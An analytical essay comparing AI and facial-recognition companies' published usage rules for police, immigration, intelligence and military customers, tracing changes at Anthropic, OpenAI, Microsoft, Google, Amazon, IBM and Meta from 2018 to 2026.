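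The Pentagon ran a real version of this test in February 2026, when Anthropic refused its demand and news of OpenAI's agreement followed within hours, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. At the time OpenAI summarised one of its red lines as no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The objection in the principles is looser, since it is only to systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate" human authorisation and limits set by humans. A company whose framework is more permissive than its public summary may be adding necessary detail or giving ground, and an outsider comparing the two texts can't easily tell which.

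Anthropic's published rules restrict an intelligence agency more than an army, which can do a great deal that doesn't involve weapons. Much of an agency's work is watching people without their consent, and Anthropic forbids that to everyone. Its exception for aggregated or anonymous data doesn't help an analyst who is interested in a particular person. Microsoft has two adjacent clauses on surveillance. The first forbids only unlawful tracking and surveillance, so it would allow an agency to act within its legal powers. The second forbids ongoing surveillance of people through their personal data without valid consent, even if it is lawful, and the agency would have to comply with both.

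OpenAI would again review the agency's project case by case. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it describes as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. An agency with legal authority and some limits on what it gathers could argue that its programme is neither, however many people it covers. Under the same heading, OpenAI also rules out retaliating against people for exercising their rights and using AI to infer someone's sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them.

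### Choosing among governments

OpenAI's principles contain the fullest published account of how one of these firms ranks governments. OpenAI gives the United States "a distinctive role" as its home jurisdiction, and expects to work with American allies. Being an ally isn't enough by itself, because some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those, OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, respect for human rights, the quality of oversight and the risks of the particular project. Even if a government passes, OpenAI still reviews each use, and it may narrow or end a partnership that keeps going wrong.

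This is a judgement about the customer, so it comes nearer to a customer-based rule than anything in OpenAI's usage policy. But OpenAI calls it a matter of priority and doesn't name any government that falls short. Two officials could easily disagree when applying the same factors to, for example, a friendly monarchy with weak courts, and OpenAI has published no worked example to settle it.

Microsoft uses a similar test for a much narrower purpose. It forbids customers to infer sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, unless a police force, court or other government body does so lawfully and under judicial oversight. The oversight must be in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". The code doesn't list these countries, so in practice the customer makes the first judgement about its own courts, even if it is a government the clause is meant to exclude.

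Anthropic is much clearer about which countries it excludes than about which governments it prefers. It updated its regional rules on the same day as its usage policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that both a user's location and a company's ownership now affect eligibility, and that China is on the unsupported list. Under the same test, organisations under Russian control lose access to Claude.ai, the API and models on cloud platforms from November 12, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

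### Who can get an exception

Anthropic's power to tailor contracts for "certain governmental customers" rests on one loosely worded sentence. The sentence does not limit these customers to the United States or to democracies, though separate regional rules narrow which governments qualify. It also exempts no restriction, so Anthropic could adjust the ban on biological weapons as well as the ban on facial recognition, as long as it judged the safeguards adequate. Anthropic would presumably never waive the ban on biological weapons, but readers have to take that on trust.

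The word "governmental", however, excludes a private contractor that buys Claude on its own account, even if its analysts work in the same building as the agency's and do the same job. For the contractor to be covered, the agency would have to obtain the terms and bring the contractor in under them.

OpenAI also openly reserves the power to make exceptions, and its power is wider than Anthropic's because it may grant them to "specific partners", which can be companies as well as governments. OpenAI is more explicit about procedure. It reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises, and the exception covers only the use and conditions it approved. National security and police customers must also stay within the principles, which gives OpenAI's exceptions a published minimum standard that Anthropic's lack.

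OpenAI tells customers they may "never" use its services for live biometric identification in public. It also says it can lift "certain restrictions", but doesn't specify which ones. It isn't clear whether "never" marks the rules OpenAI won't waive or is just emphasis.

Microsoft's code of conduct has no general clause about governments. It attaches exceptions to individual rules, such as the one that lets approved customers identify people by face. This is clearer, since anyone can see which rules have exceptions, but it requires Microsoft to foresee every exception it might want. Anthropic and OpenAI have left themselves free to make exceptions they did not foresee.

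OpenAI compares its method to the common law, in which principles become clearer as cases accumulate. The comparison is imperfect because courts publish their judgments so that later litigants can rely on them. OpenAI says it will share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, and will communicate any resulting changes to the principles. A police chief preparing an application would therefore not know how OpenAI had decided the previous one.

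### How the wording has changed since 2024

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an academic survey of 30 developers, counted 127 distinct restrictions in their policies and found that developers differed widely in what they prohibited. Klyman also noted that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced these restrictions. The firms still write their own rules, but their treatment of state customers has changed considerably since then.

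In June 2024 Anthropic's rules came much closer to barring police as customers than they do today. They forbade "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" and allowed only back-office work, such as training, call-centre support and accounting, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. The current rules list prohibited uses instead, so a police force only has to check that its project is not among them, which is a much easier test to meet.

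Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the change of approach and said the exceptions had made it hard to tell what the company permitted. The company added that the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited", but the 2024 and 2026 texts seem to treat at least two cases differently.

The first is a police laboratory that wants Claude to check the arithmetic in its blood-alcohol tests. Under the 2024 policy, this was an official law enforcement application and didn't fit either exception. Nothing in the current policy obviously forbids it, as long as Claude doesn't recommend a decision about the driver.

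The rule on searching for missing persons has changed in the opposite direction. In 2024 Anthropic's policy allowed such searches by name. The current policy has no such exception, and it forbids tracking a person through stored data without consent, which a missing person cannot give. The police might appeal to the permission for "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts", but that argument is weak because it requires "legal" to describe only the research. Anthropic surely doesn't want to stop the police looking for trafficked children, but a cautious police lawyer would find the current policy less clear than the old one.

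Anthropic's weapons clause has also grown. In 2024 it covered making, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons and other systems meant to harm people. It now also covers software for testing or operating them, and converting ordinary drones into weapons. Anthropic says most of its 2026 changes are clarifications, based partly on misuse it saw over the previous year in surveillance, weapons development and influence operations.

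OpenAI has brought back approval in advance, which it dropped in 2022, for one class of work. In 2021 it had detailed case-by-case requirements for what developers could build, and by early 2022 it ran a process called App Review. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. The October 2025 *Usage policies* required approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", and the 2026 revision added the police.

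Changelogs are an unreliable record of such shifts. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in its January 10, 2024 revision, but the changelog entry mentions only clearer and "more service-specific guidance". The 2026 entry is much more explicit about what changed.

### One model, several sellers

Customers can buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Microsoft, and their rules differ. Microsoft's code of conduct covers all inputs and outputs of the models in its Azure OpenAI service, and has no general approval step for police, military or intelligence work. A sheriff's office that wants to summarise witness statements therefore needs OpenAI's prior review if it buys from OpenAI, but can start without approval under Microsoft's code.

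For other jobs, Microsoft is stricter. OpenAI might approve the emotion-reading request, but Microsoft's rule allows no exception for it. In a few cases, the firms forbid the same thing but differ over who can lift the ban. A foreign police force that wants to identify people by face would apply to Microsoft for modified filtering. At OpenAI, it would need a case-by-case exception, if OpenAI grants them for that rule.

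These differences give customers some reason to shop around, but they don't prove that anyone does. A large agency will also have negotiated a contract that replaces some of the published rules. OpenAI now requires its approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. This gives it a say over who resells them, but doesn't make a reseller's customers follow the same rules as OpenAI's own customers.

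Claude's rules vary less between sellers, because Anthropic's usage policy applies whichever company sells the model. In March 2024, the terms for Claude on Google's cloud already limited use to the countries Anthropic supports (Anthropic, 2024). That limit depended only on the customer's location, so a Chinese-owned firm with an office in a supported country could have qualified. Such a firm no longer can, because Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule also applies to customers who use third-party clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

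Federal agencies that buy Claude through Carahsoft keep the policy that applied when their order began, so an agency that ordered in October 2026 is under the previous policy, while one that ordered in December is under the new one. The two versions differ little for most purposes, because much of the revision was clarification. The difference matters more where Anthropic added a requirement, such as the new controls on Claude when it operates physical equipment without human approval.

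These clauses will soon apply to more public bodies. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an agreement of October 27, 2026 with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to bring Claude "to all levels of government". The agreement gives government buyers a 40% discount. Those buyers include cities, which run police departments, so Anthropic is offering the discount to some customers whose central work it forbids Claude to do.

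### The same act by a state and by a company

Anthropic permits tracking that individuals have agreed to, and gives anti-money-laundering screening on a financial account as an example. A bank could therefore use Claude to check a customer's transactions for signs of money laundering, because he accepted screening when he opened the account. He made no such agreement with the police, so if they used Claude for the same analysis, it would count as monitoring in a law enforcement investigation, which Anthropic forbids.

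Consent explains that difference without any rule about who the customer is, but it explains less about immigration. Anthropic treats recommendations on asylum or citizenship as high-risk work, which it allows if a qualified person reviews each one and the applicant knows AI was involved. It forbids recommending an arrest even with a reviewer. An immigration service could therefore have Claude recommend refusing someone asylum but probably not detaining them afterwards, although the refusal may well do them more harm.

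Microsoft's rules are stricter for police than for companies in one respect and looser in another. A shop in Chicago can apply for permission to match faces, but the Chicago police cannot get it. The police may, however, lawfully infer sensitive information about people without their consent, while the shop may not. The first rule fits the argument that mistakes do more damage when the user can arrest people. The second rests on the opposite idea, that a public body under independent courts deserves more trust than a business. Both ideas are reasonable, but it is less clear why the first should govern face matching and the second everything else a computer can infer about a person.

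The exceptions further favour the state. Anthropic's rules make no exception for a private detective who wants to use Claude to follow someone, but an intelligence agency can ask the firm for a tailored contract. OpenAI would consider an application from either. Anthropic's arrangement makes sense if warrants, inspectors and legislatures restrain the agency better than the law restrains the detective. If they don't, Anthropic is offering its most flexible terms only to the customers who can do the most damage with them.

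## Police and immigration enforcement

Microsoft's rule against facial recognition by US police dates from June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. Protests against police racism had spread across the country, and critics had already objected that facial recognition made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Within four days of one another, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on selling it. The limits differed in what they covered, which customers they applied to and how long they lasted, though people often remember them as one police ban.

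### The pledges of June 2020

IBM moved first, on June 8, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported this as a departure from the whole market. IBM withdrew the product from every customer, not only the police, and set no end date. In the same letter, IBM (2020) opposed anybody's use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Krishna also called for a national dialogue on whether police should use it at all, according to CRN's *Arvind Krishna*.

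Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the Home Office, the British ministry for immigration and policing. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the platform would begin with fingerprints and later match faces for immigration officers and then for police. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which picking faces out of a crowd would typically require. The contract is consistent with the letter, since a system built for one ministry isn't a general product. It is harder to reconcile with IBM's statement of September 2020 that searching a database for a face, as the Home Office platform does, was the kind of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". TechSpot found from archived copies that IBM's web post about the 2020 decision had apparently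 disappeared in early 2022.

On June 10, 2020, Amazon pledged a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without explaining why. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of Amazon's terms from June 26, 2020 onward limited the moratorium to "criminal investigations", a limit that was not in the original announcement.

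The narrower wording became important in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project to use Rekognition to search lawfully acquired images for weapons, nudity, explosives and other items. Amazon said that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that the moratorium applied only to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. It denied having relaxed the moratorium. The FBI would not tell Computer Weekly whether it could use the face features, and Amazon did not answer when asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies at all.

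AWS still had the moratorium in its service terms in May 2026. Yet the same terms set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which the moratorium forbids police departments to do. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on a match, and the agency must publicly disclose that it uses facial recognition. Sustained surveillance of one person requires a warrant or similar review, except in emergencies. These conditions would make sense if the FBI counts as a "law enforcement agency" but not as a "police department", or if Amazon is keeping them ready for when the moratorium ends. The terms don't make clear which explanation is right, and they don't specify a country. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee alleged in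 a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling Rekognition to UK law enforcement, while Amazon maintains that it has kept the moratorium.

Microsoft came last, on June 11, when Brad Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it. Because the pledge would end when such a law passed, Microsoft had a strong interest in what the law permitted. Microsoft was not selling the technology to police departments at the time (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*), so the pledge ended no existing sales. Smith also worried that if every responsible company left this market, police would buy from companies that took no stance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the announcement but objected that Microsoft was backing state bills that would legitimise police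 use of the technology.

IBM's pledge was the broadest of these and held up worst. Its "general purpose" wording left IBM free to return to the market one government at a time. Amazon's and Microsoft's bans were narrower from the start, and both companies were still publishing them years later.

### Four missing words

On May 1, 2024, Microsoft changed the code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI service. The new text barred use "by or for" US police departments. TechCrunch reported a complete ban that included text and speech models, in a story reproduced by Slashdot's *Microsoft Bans US Police Departments From Using Enterprise AI Tool*. The next day, Microsoft told PYMNTS that the text should have included the phrase "for facial recognition purposes". TechCrunch rewrote its story, and the later version, quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool*,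 describes Microsoft as reaffirming an existing ban.

Without those four words, the combined rule had become a customer-based rule, so a city police force could not have used the service even to translate a witness interview or summarise a case file.

The corrected clause changed Microsoft's policy very little, and far less than the mistaken version would have. Microsoft's earlier terms already barred all customers, including police, from using pictures of faces to identify people, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

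The wording of Microsoft's May 1 code may really have been a mistake. A week earlier, Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, had announced Draft One, a tool that writes police reports using a model from Azure OpenAI. TechCrunch said it was unclear whether Microsoft was reacting to that launch. Critics had attacked the product, so Microsoft could conceivably have imposed a ban hastily and then retreated. But Axon had been developing Draft One on Microsoft's service since early 2023, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). The May 1 code would have banned a product that Microsoft had helped to build and was promoting as a success that October.

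The omission may also have occurred because someone copied the clause from Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, which covered a separate face-analysis service and barred use "by or for a police department in the United States" without naming a purpose. The shorter wording does less harm in a code for a product that only analyses faces, but it would still have stopped a police department from using the service to find bystanders' faces so it could blur them before releasing a video. When Microsoft merged its codes in 2025, it applied the longer wording to all the services and narrowed the barred customer to "a state or local police department".

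### City police, the FBI and foreign forces

The 2020 pledge partly explains why Microsoft names state and local police. The protests were about local policing, and Americans usually use "police department" to mean a city or county force. A promise to wait for an American law also makes little sense as a rule for police in France. But Microsoft could have made the FBI wait for the same law, so the condition can't explain why the ban leaves out federal agencies. Microsoft may have left them out because they are large customers, but its code gives no reason.

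Microsoft has a separate worldwide ban on live face matching with mobile cameras. It covers, for example, a patrol officer using a body camera to check passers-by against a database of suspects or former inmates. Microsoft had already refused a California police department that wanted to do this, Biometric Update reported. There is a good case for singling out this use, because the picture may be blurred or taken at an angle, and an armed officer may act on a false match within seconds, while a detective searching a database has time to check.

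The ban on mobile cameras does not cover fixed cameras, and TechCrunch saw this in 2024 as leaving some leeway. Another clause in the 2025 code removes most of that leeway by forbidding every customer to identify people in real time without their consent. Federal agencies and foreign forces can still seek Microsoft's approval to match stored images after the event.

### Report-writing, contractors and Clearview

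Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and turns it into a draft report, which the officer must review and sign. Axon, which sells the tool, says it halves report-writing time for most officers. In the company's own blind comparison, 24 evaluators rated reports written with the tool as good as officers' own in three of five categories and better in two. Critics quoted by TechCrunch worried that the model would invent facts or reproduce racial bias.

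Prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide whether to charge someone, so an invented detail could do as much harm as a false face match. Microsoft's police clause doesn't apply to Axon's report-drafting tool, because the tool involves no faces. Microsoft's general rule on human oversight does apply, and the officer's signature is presumably meant to satisfy it. If Axon bought the model directly from OpenAI today, it would need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement work. Anthropic's ban on suggesting whom to arrest or prosecute is harder to apply, because a draft that calls a suspect "aggressive" could make a charge more likely without recommending one.

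Axon is also a contractor, so Microsoft's "by or for" wording would stop it from adding face matching to the tool for a US city police force. The same wording seems to cover a federal agency that runs a face search as a favour to local police. Amazon's moratorium might not cover such a search, because it mentions only use "by police departments". Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether local police could access the face features through the FBI, but Amazon's reply did not answer the question.

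Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web into a searchable face database, and its main customers are police and other government agencies. The ACLU sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview may not give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to the database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years. Outside Illinois, police can therefore use the database while most private companies cannot, which is the reverse of Microsoft's police clause.

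Clearview's limit came from a lawsuit, so it is poor evidence of what the company thinks is right. The result can still be defended, because a stalker with access to such a database could do serious harm, and no court supervises a stalker's searches. The argument for excluding the police instead is that their mistakes can put someone in jail. Which customer to exclude depends on which harm seems more likely and how well the courts control the police. A rule based on use would avoid that choice. Microsoft, for example, forbids all its customers from building face databases by untargeted scraping, which would rule out Clearview's method regardless of the buyer.

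### Anthropic and federal law enforcement in 2025

Anthropic's limits on surveillance caused open friction with the Trump administration months before the dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two unnamed senior officials who said Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The company would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The same limits restricted the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully.

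Anthropic had not refused these agencies as customers. It had agreed to offer Claude across the federal government for $1, and the agencies could use it for other work. But the contractors had few alternatives. They got Claude through Amazon's government cloud, and the officials said Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

The officials suspected that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. Albergotti gives no example and notes that the position had long been in effect, which counts against the suspicion. The officials also complained that Anthropic used the term "domestic surveillance" without defining it. The policy language Gizmodo quoted at the time seems broad rather than vague. It forbade tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and the quoted clause made no exception for a warrant. OpenAI's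 policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that legal authority was enough. So the practical disagreement was over whether a warrant could replace the consent of the person being monitored.

One official said Anthropic's position amounted to a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. That is true, but it would be true of almost any limit of this kind. Albergotti himself objected that an agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about whether it uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. But a spreadsheet can't read a suspect's messages and decide which ones matter, and Microsoft also restricts what police may do with its AI services. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account comes almost entirely from the government's side.

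### Immigration enforcement as a customer

*Deportation Dollars* (Weill-Greenberg and Corey, 2026) calculates from federal spending data that ICE awarded $8.4 billion to more than 1,100 companies between January 2025 and August 2026. That total includes weapons and handcuffs, so it does not measure spending on AI.

A better guide is the list of AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, published in January 2026. Law enforcement was the most common purpose listed, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop reported that the list included Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, for the first time. One Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and lists of past arrests. According to DHS's entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, officers need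 accurate addresses from these records to build "enforcement leads". DHS initially presumed that the tool was "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards, but then decided that it was not.

Another Palantir tool uses a language model to summarise tips from the public so that staff can find the urgent ones faster, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. FedScoop describes the models as commercially available and not trained on the agency's data. That description would fit almost any developer's model, and developers' rules may differ a good deal. Anthropic would probably forbid a tool like ELITE, which uses stored records to locate people who haven't consented. OpenAI would allow such a tool only with OpenAI's approval. Microsoft's clause on facial recognition by state and local police doesn't cover ICE or address lookups.

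The DHS list has two entries for Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that agents use on their phones. Customs and Border Protection operates it and ICE has access, according to Tech Policy Press. If such an app ran on Microsoft's services, Microsoft's worldwide ban on mobile cameras would apply, but its ban on US police would not. Amazon's terms have a larger gap because deportation is mostly a civil matter in US law, and both the moratorium and the conditions for law enforcement agencies concern criminal investigations. Read literally, neither would restrict an ICE officer who used face comparison to find someone for deportation.

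The companies came under pressure to explain themselves in January 2026, after the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) reported that hundreds of technology workers protested, while most of the industry's leading executives stayed silent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that "what's happening with ICE is going too far", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026). He distinguished ICE's actions from deporting violent criminals. Dario Amodei told NBC News that Anthropic had "no current contracts with ICE", People of Color in Tech (2026) reported. Both men also praised President Trump.

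Neither Altman's statement nor Amodei's amounts to a rule against ICE as a customer. Altman was giving an opinion of the agency, not announcing a decision about whether to sell to it. Amodei's answer was more specific, but it would still be true if a contractor had built Claude into something ICE uses. He was also describing the present, and made no promise about later contracts.

A Guardian investigation based on leaked documents, reported by Reuters, found that ICE had more than tripled the data it kept in Microsoft's cloud in the six months to January 2026. ICE also appeared to be using Microsoft's AI products to search and analyse that data. According to Windows Central, Microsoft's position had shifted. In December 2025 the company reportedly said it had no current contracts that "support immigration enforcement". In January it confirmed contracts with ICE and DHS but said it had no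 AI contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities".

The January wording doesn't cover a general contract for cloud storage and AI search, because such a contract isn't tied specifically to enforcement, even if deportation officers use it all day. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft said that it supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools through partners, that its terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians, and that "we do not believe ICE is engaged in such activity". Microsoft was defending a rule based on how customers use its products, and that defence depends on what it knows about a customer it supplies through other companies.

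## Armed forces: from general bans to lists of forbidden uses

Street protests prompted the limits on police customers in 2020. Google had already limited its military work in 2018, after a protest by its own staff. Between 2018 and the end of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta (which publishes the open-weight Llama models) all loosened their published rules on military work. The table compares the old and new wording.

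| Change | Before | After | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | No published AI principles | No weapons, no AI with injury as its "principal purpose or implementation", no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | AI raises "equally powerful questions about its use" |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development", no "military and warfare" | Do not "harm yourself or others", for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer text, and room to discuss national security work |
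| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare" | The same ban, with an exception for US national security users and later for allies | American open models should succeed ahead of China's |
| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 list | No list, but oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Democracies should lead in AI |

### Project Maven and Google's principles

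Under Project Maven, Google supplied the Pentagon with AI for analysing drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. In a letter quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the protesters wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google published its principles days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

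Google promised its staff much less than they had asked for. In *AI at Google*, it refused to build weapons, AI for surveillance outside international norms, and AI whose purpose breaks international law or human rights. It also refused anything likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. So Google restricted specific uses from the start and never published a ban on military customers.

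The principles might not even have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage is mainly for observation, and any injury comes later, if somebody fires. Google could have argued that such software didn't "directly facilitate" injury, though its critics could have disagreed. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against the project, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance pledge left too much room. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

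Maven continued without Google. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named the Maven Smart System as one of the platforms it was using to give military staff access to generative AI.

### OpenAI's deleted words

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI removed the second example that day without announcing it, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the new policy still barred everyone, including militaries, from using the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI also ruled out communications surveillance, according to Engadget's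 *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024).

The reasoning behind the change seems to be that the rule exists to prevent physical harm, which armies do mostly with weapons. Much of their other work is paperwork, transport and repairs. A ban on weapons and injury would therefore prevent the harm without blocking as much harmless work as a ban on all military use.

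Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, rejected the distinction between weapons and other military uses. She told The Intercept that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, and that a company would be "disingenuous" to support that system while denying any part in weapons. Her objection is strong for software that passes orders to an artillery battery and much weaker for payroll software.

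### Four jobs under the old and new wording

Suppose four customers had approached OpenAI in December 2023 and again in February 2024.

The old policy, on any natural reading of "military", forbade an army's supply corps to use the company's models to forecast demand for spare parts or schedule fuel lorries. The new one allows both, even if the fuel is for tanks on their way to the front. This matters commercially because much of the Pentagon's AI work consists of routine office chores, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Ordering shells is a harder case, since buying a weapon is neither developing nor using one. OpenAI's current policy settles it by also forbidding "procurement".

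OpenAI said it was unclear whether its old policy allowed a military network team to look for flaws in its own software. If "military" described the customer, the policy excluded the team, but if it described fighting, the team could argue that patching software isn't fighting. The new policy allows the work. It is less clear about attacking an enemy's network, because it forbids "unauthorized activities" against computer systems without specifying whose authorisation counts. The attackers' commander has presumably approved the attack, but the network's owner has not. In October 2025 OpenAI won an agreement worth up to $3.5 million with US Cyber Command, which both defends and attacks networks. The contract record at HigherGov describes the work only as "AI platform training".

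The old policy plainly forbade an air force from using a model to rank buildings for a strike. The new one probably does too, since Felix said the ban on injuring others applies to the military. But the new rule applies less clearly to work further removed from the strike. If a model only summarises intelligence reports, and an officer uses the summaries to draw up a target list, the old ban covered that use, but under the new rule it is hard to say that anyone has used the model to injure people.

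The fourth customer is a private company that writes battery software for a drone maker, which sells to the army. If the drone carries explosives, both policies forbid the work, provided that battery software counts as developing a weapon. If it carries only a camera, the new policy allows the work. The old one would have forbidden it if "military" described the activity, but not if it described only the customer, because the subcontractor is a civilian business. Google had a better method for such cases in its 2018 principles, where it said it would consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use and whether it was selling a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. Google would probably have accepted a subcontractor using an ordinary coding assistant, and would have refused one that wanted a custom guidance system.

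### Did OpenAI only clarify its ban?

OpenAI first said it had rewritten its policy to make it clearer and more readable. It then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on.

OpenAI did clarify its policy, but it also reversed much of the ban. The explanation fits the network team's case, where the old wording was ambiguous, but not that of the supply corps, whose request went from forbidden to allowed. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by keeping the ban and adding an exception for cyber defence. Felix also declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, although the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI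 researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law.

### Meta's exception and Google's reversal

Meta kept the ban on military uses in its acceptable use policy for Llama, but in November 2024 it announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the democratic world would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to further allies in Europe and Asia.

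The exception made Meta's rule depend on the customer's nationality. The US Army could use Llama to schedule fuel lorries, but Brazil's army was still banned from using it for the same task. OpenAI's 2024 wording did not distinguish between countries' armies.

Google went further in February 2025, when it dropped its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance, a reversal noted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles replaced Google's 2018 refusal to build AI whose purpose violated international law and human rights with a promise of oversight intended to keep its work in line with them.

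OpenAI had replaced a broad ban with a list of forbidden uses, whereas Google started with a list and removed it. In 2018 Google was worried about what its technology might do to people, but in 2025 its concern was who would have the best technology. It is hard to see why global competition requires a company to drop a pledge against surveillance that violates international norms.

### Were the old bans ever enforced?

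Critics could say that these companies gave up very little, because nobody had enforced the bans. The evidence for this is fairly strong in OpenAI's case. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban. Custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. By the time OpenAI explained the deletion, it was "already working with DARPA", as its spokesperson told Engadget. OpenAI may still have turned some military customers away, since such refusals seldom become public.

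But the ban seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI said it changed the policy partly to gain "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work. A government lawyer who reads "military and warfare" in a list of forbidden uses may well advise against buying, even if the supplier would never check how the product was used.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been unable to win the contract anyway.

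Meta was the least able to enforce its rules, because Llama is open-weight. Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta replied that this broke its policy. The ban mostly restrained customers willing to obey it, including US agencies and their contractors.

### The July 2025 agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI to prototype AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", DefenseScoop reported. On July 14 CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with limited supervision. A month earlier, a Pentagon official had described the same kind of work to Breaking Defense (2025), which compared the systems to virtual assistants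 that could take over mundane tasks.

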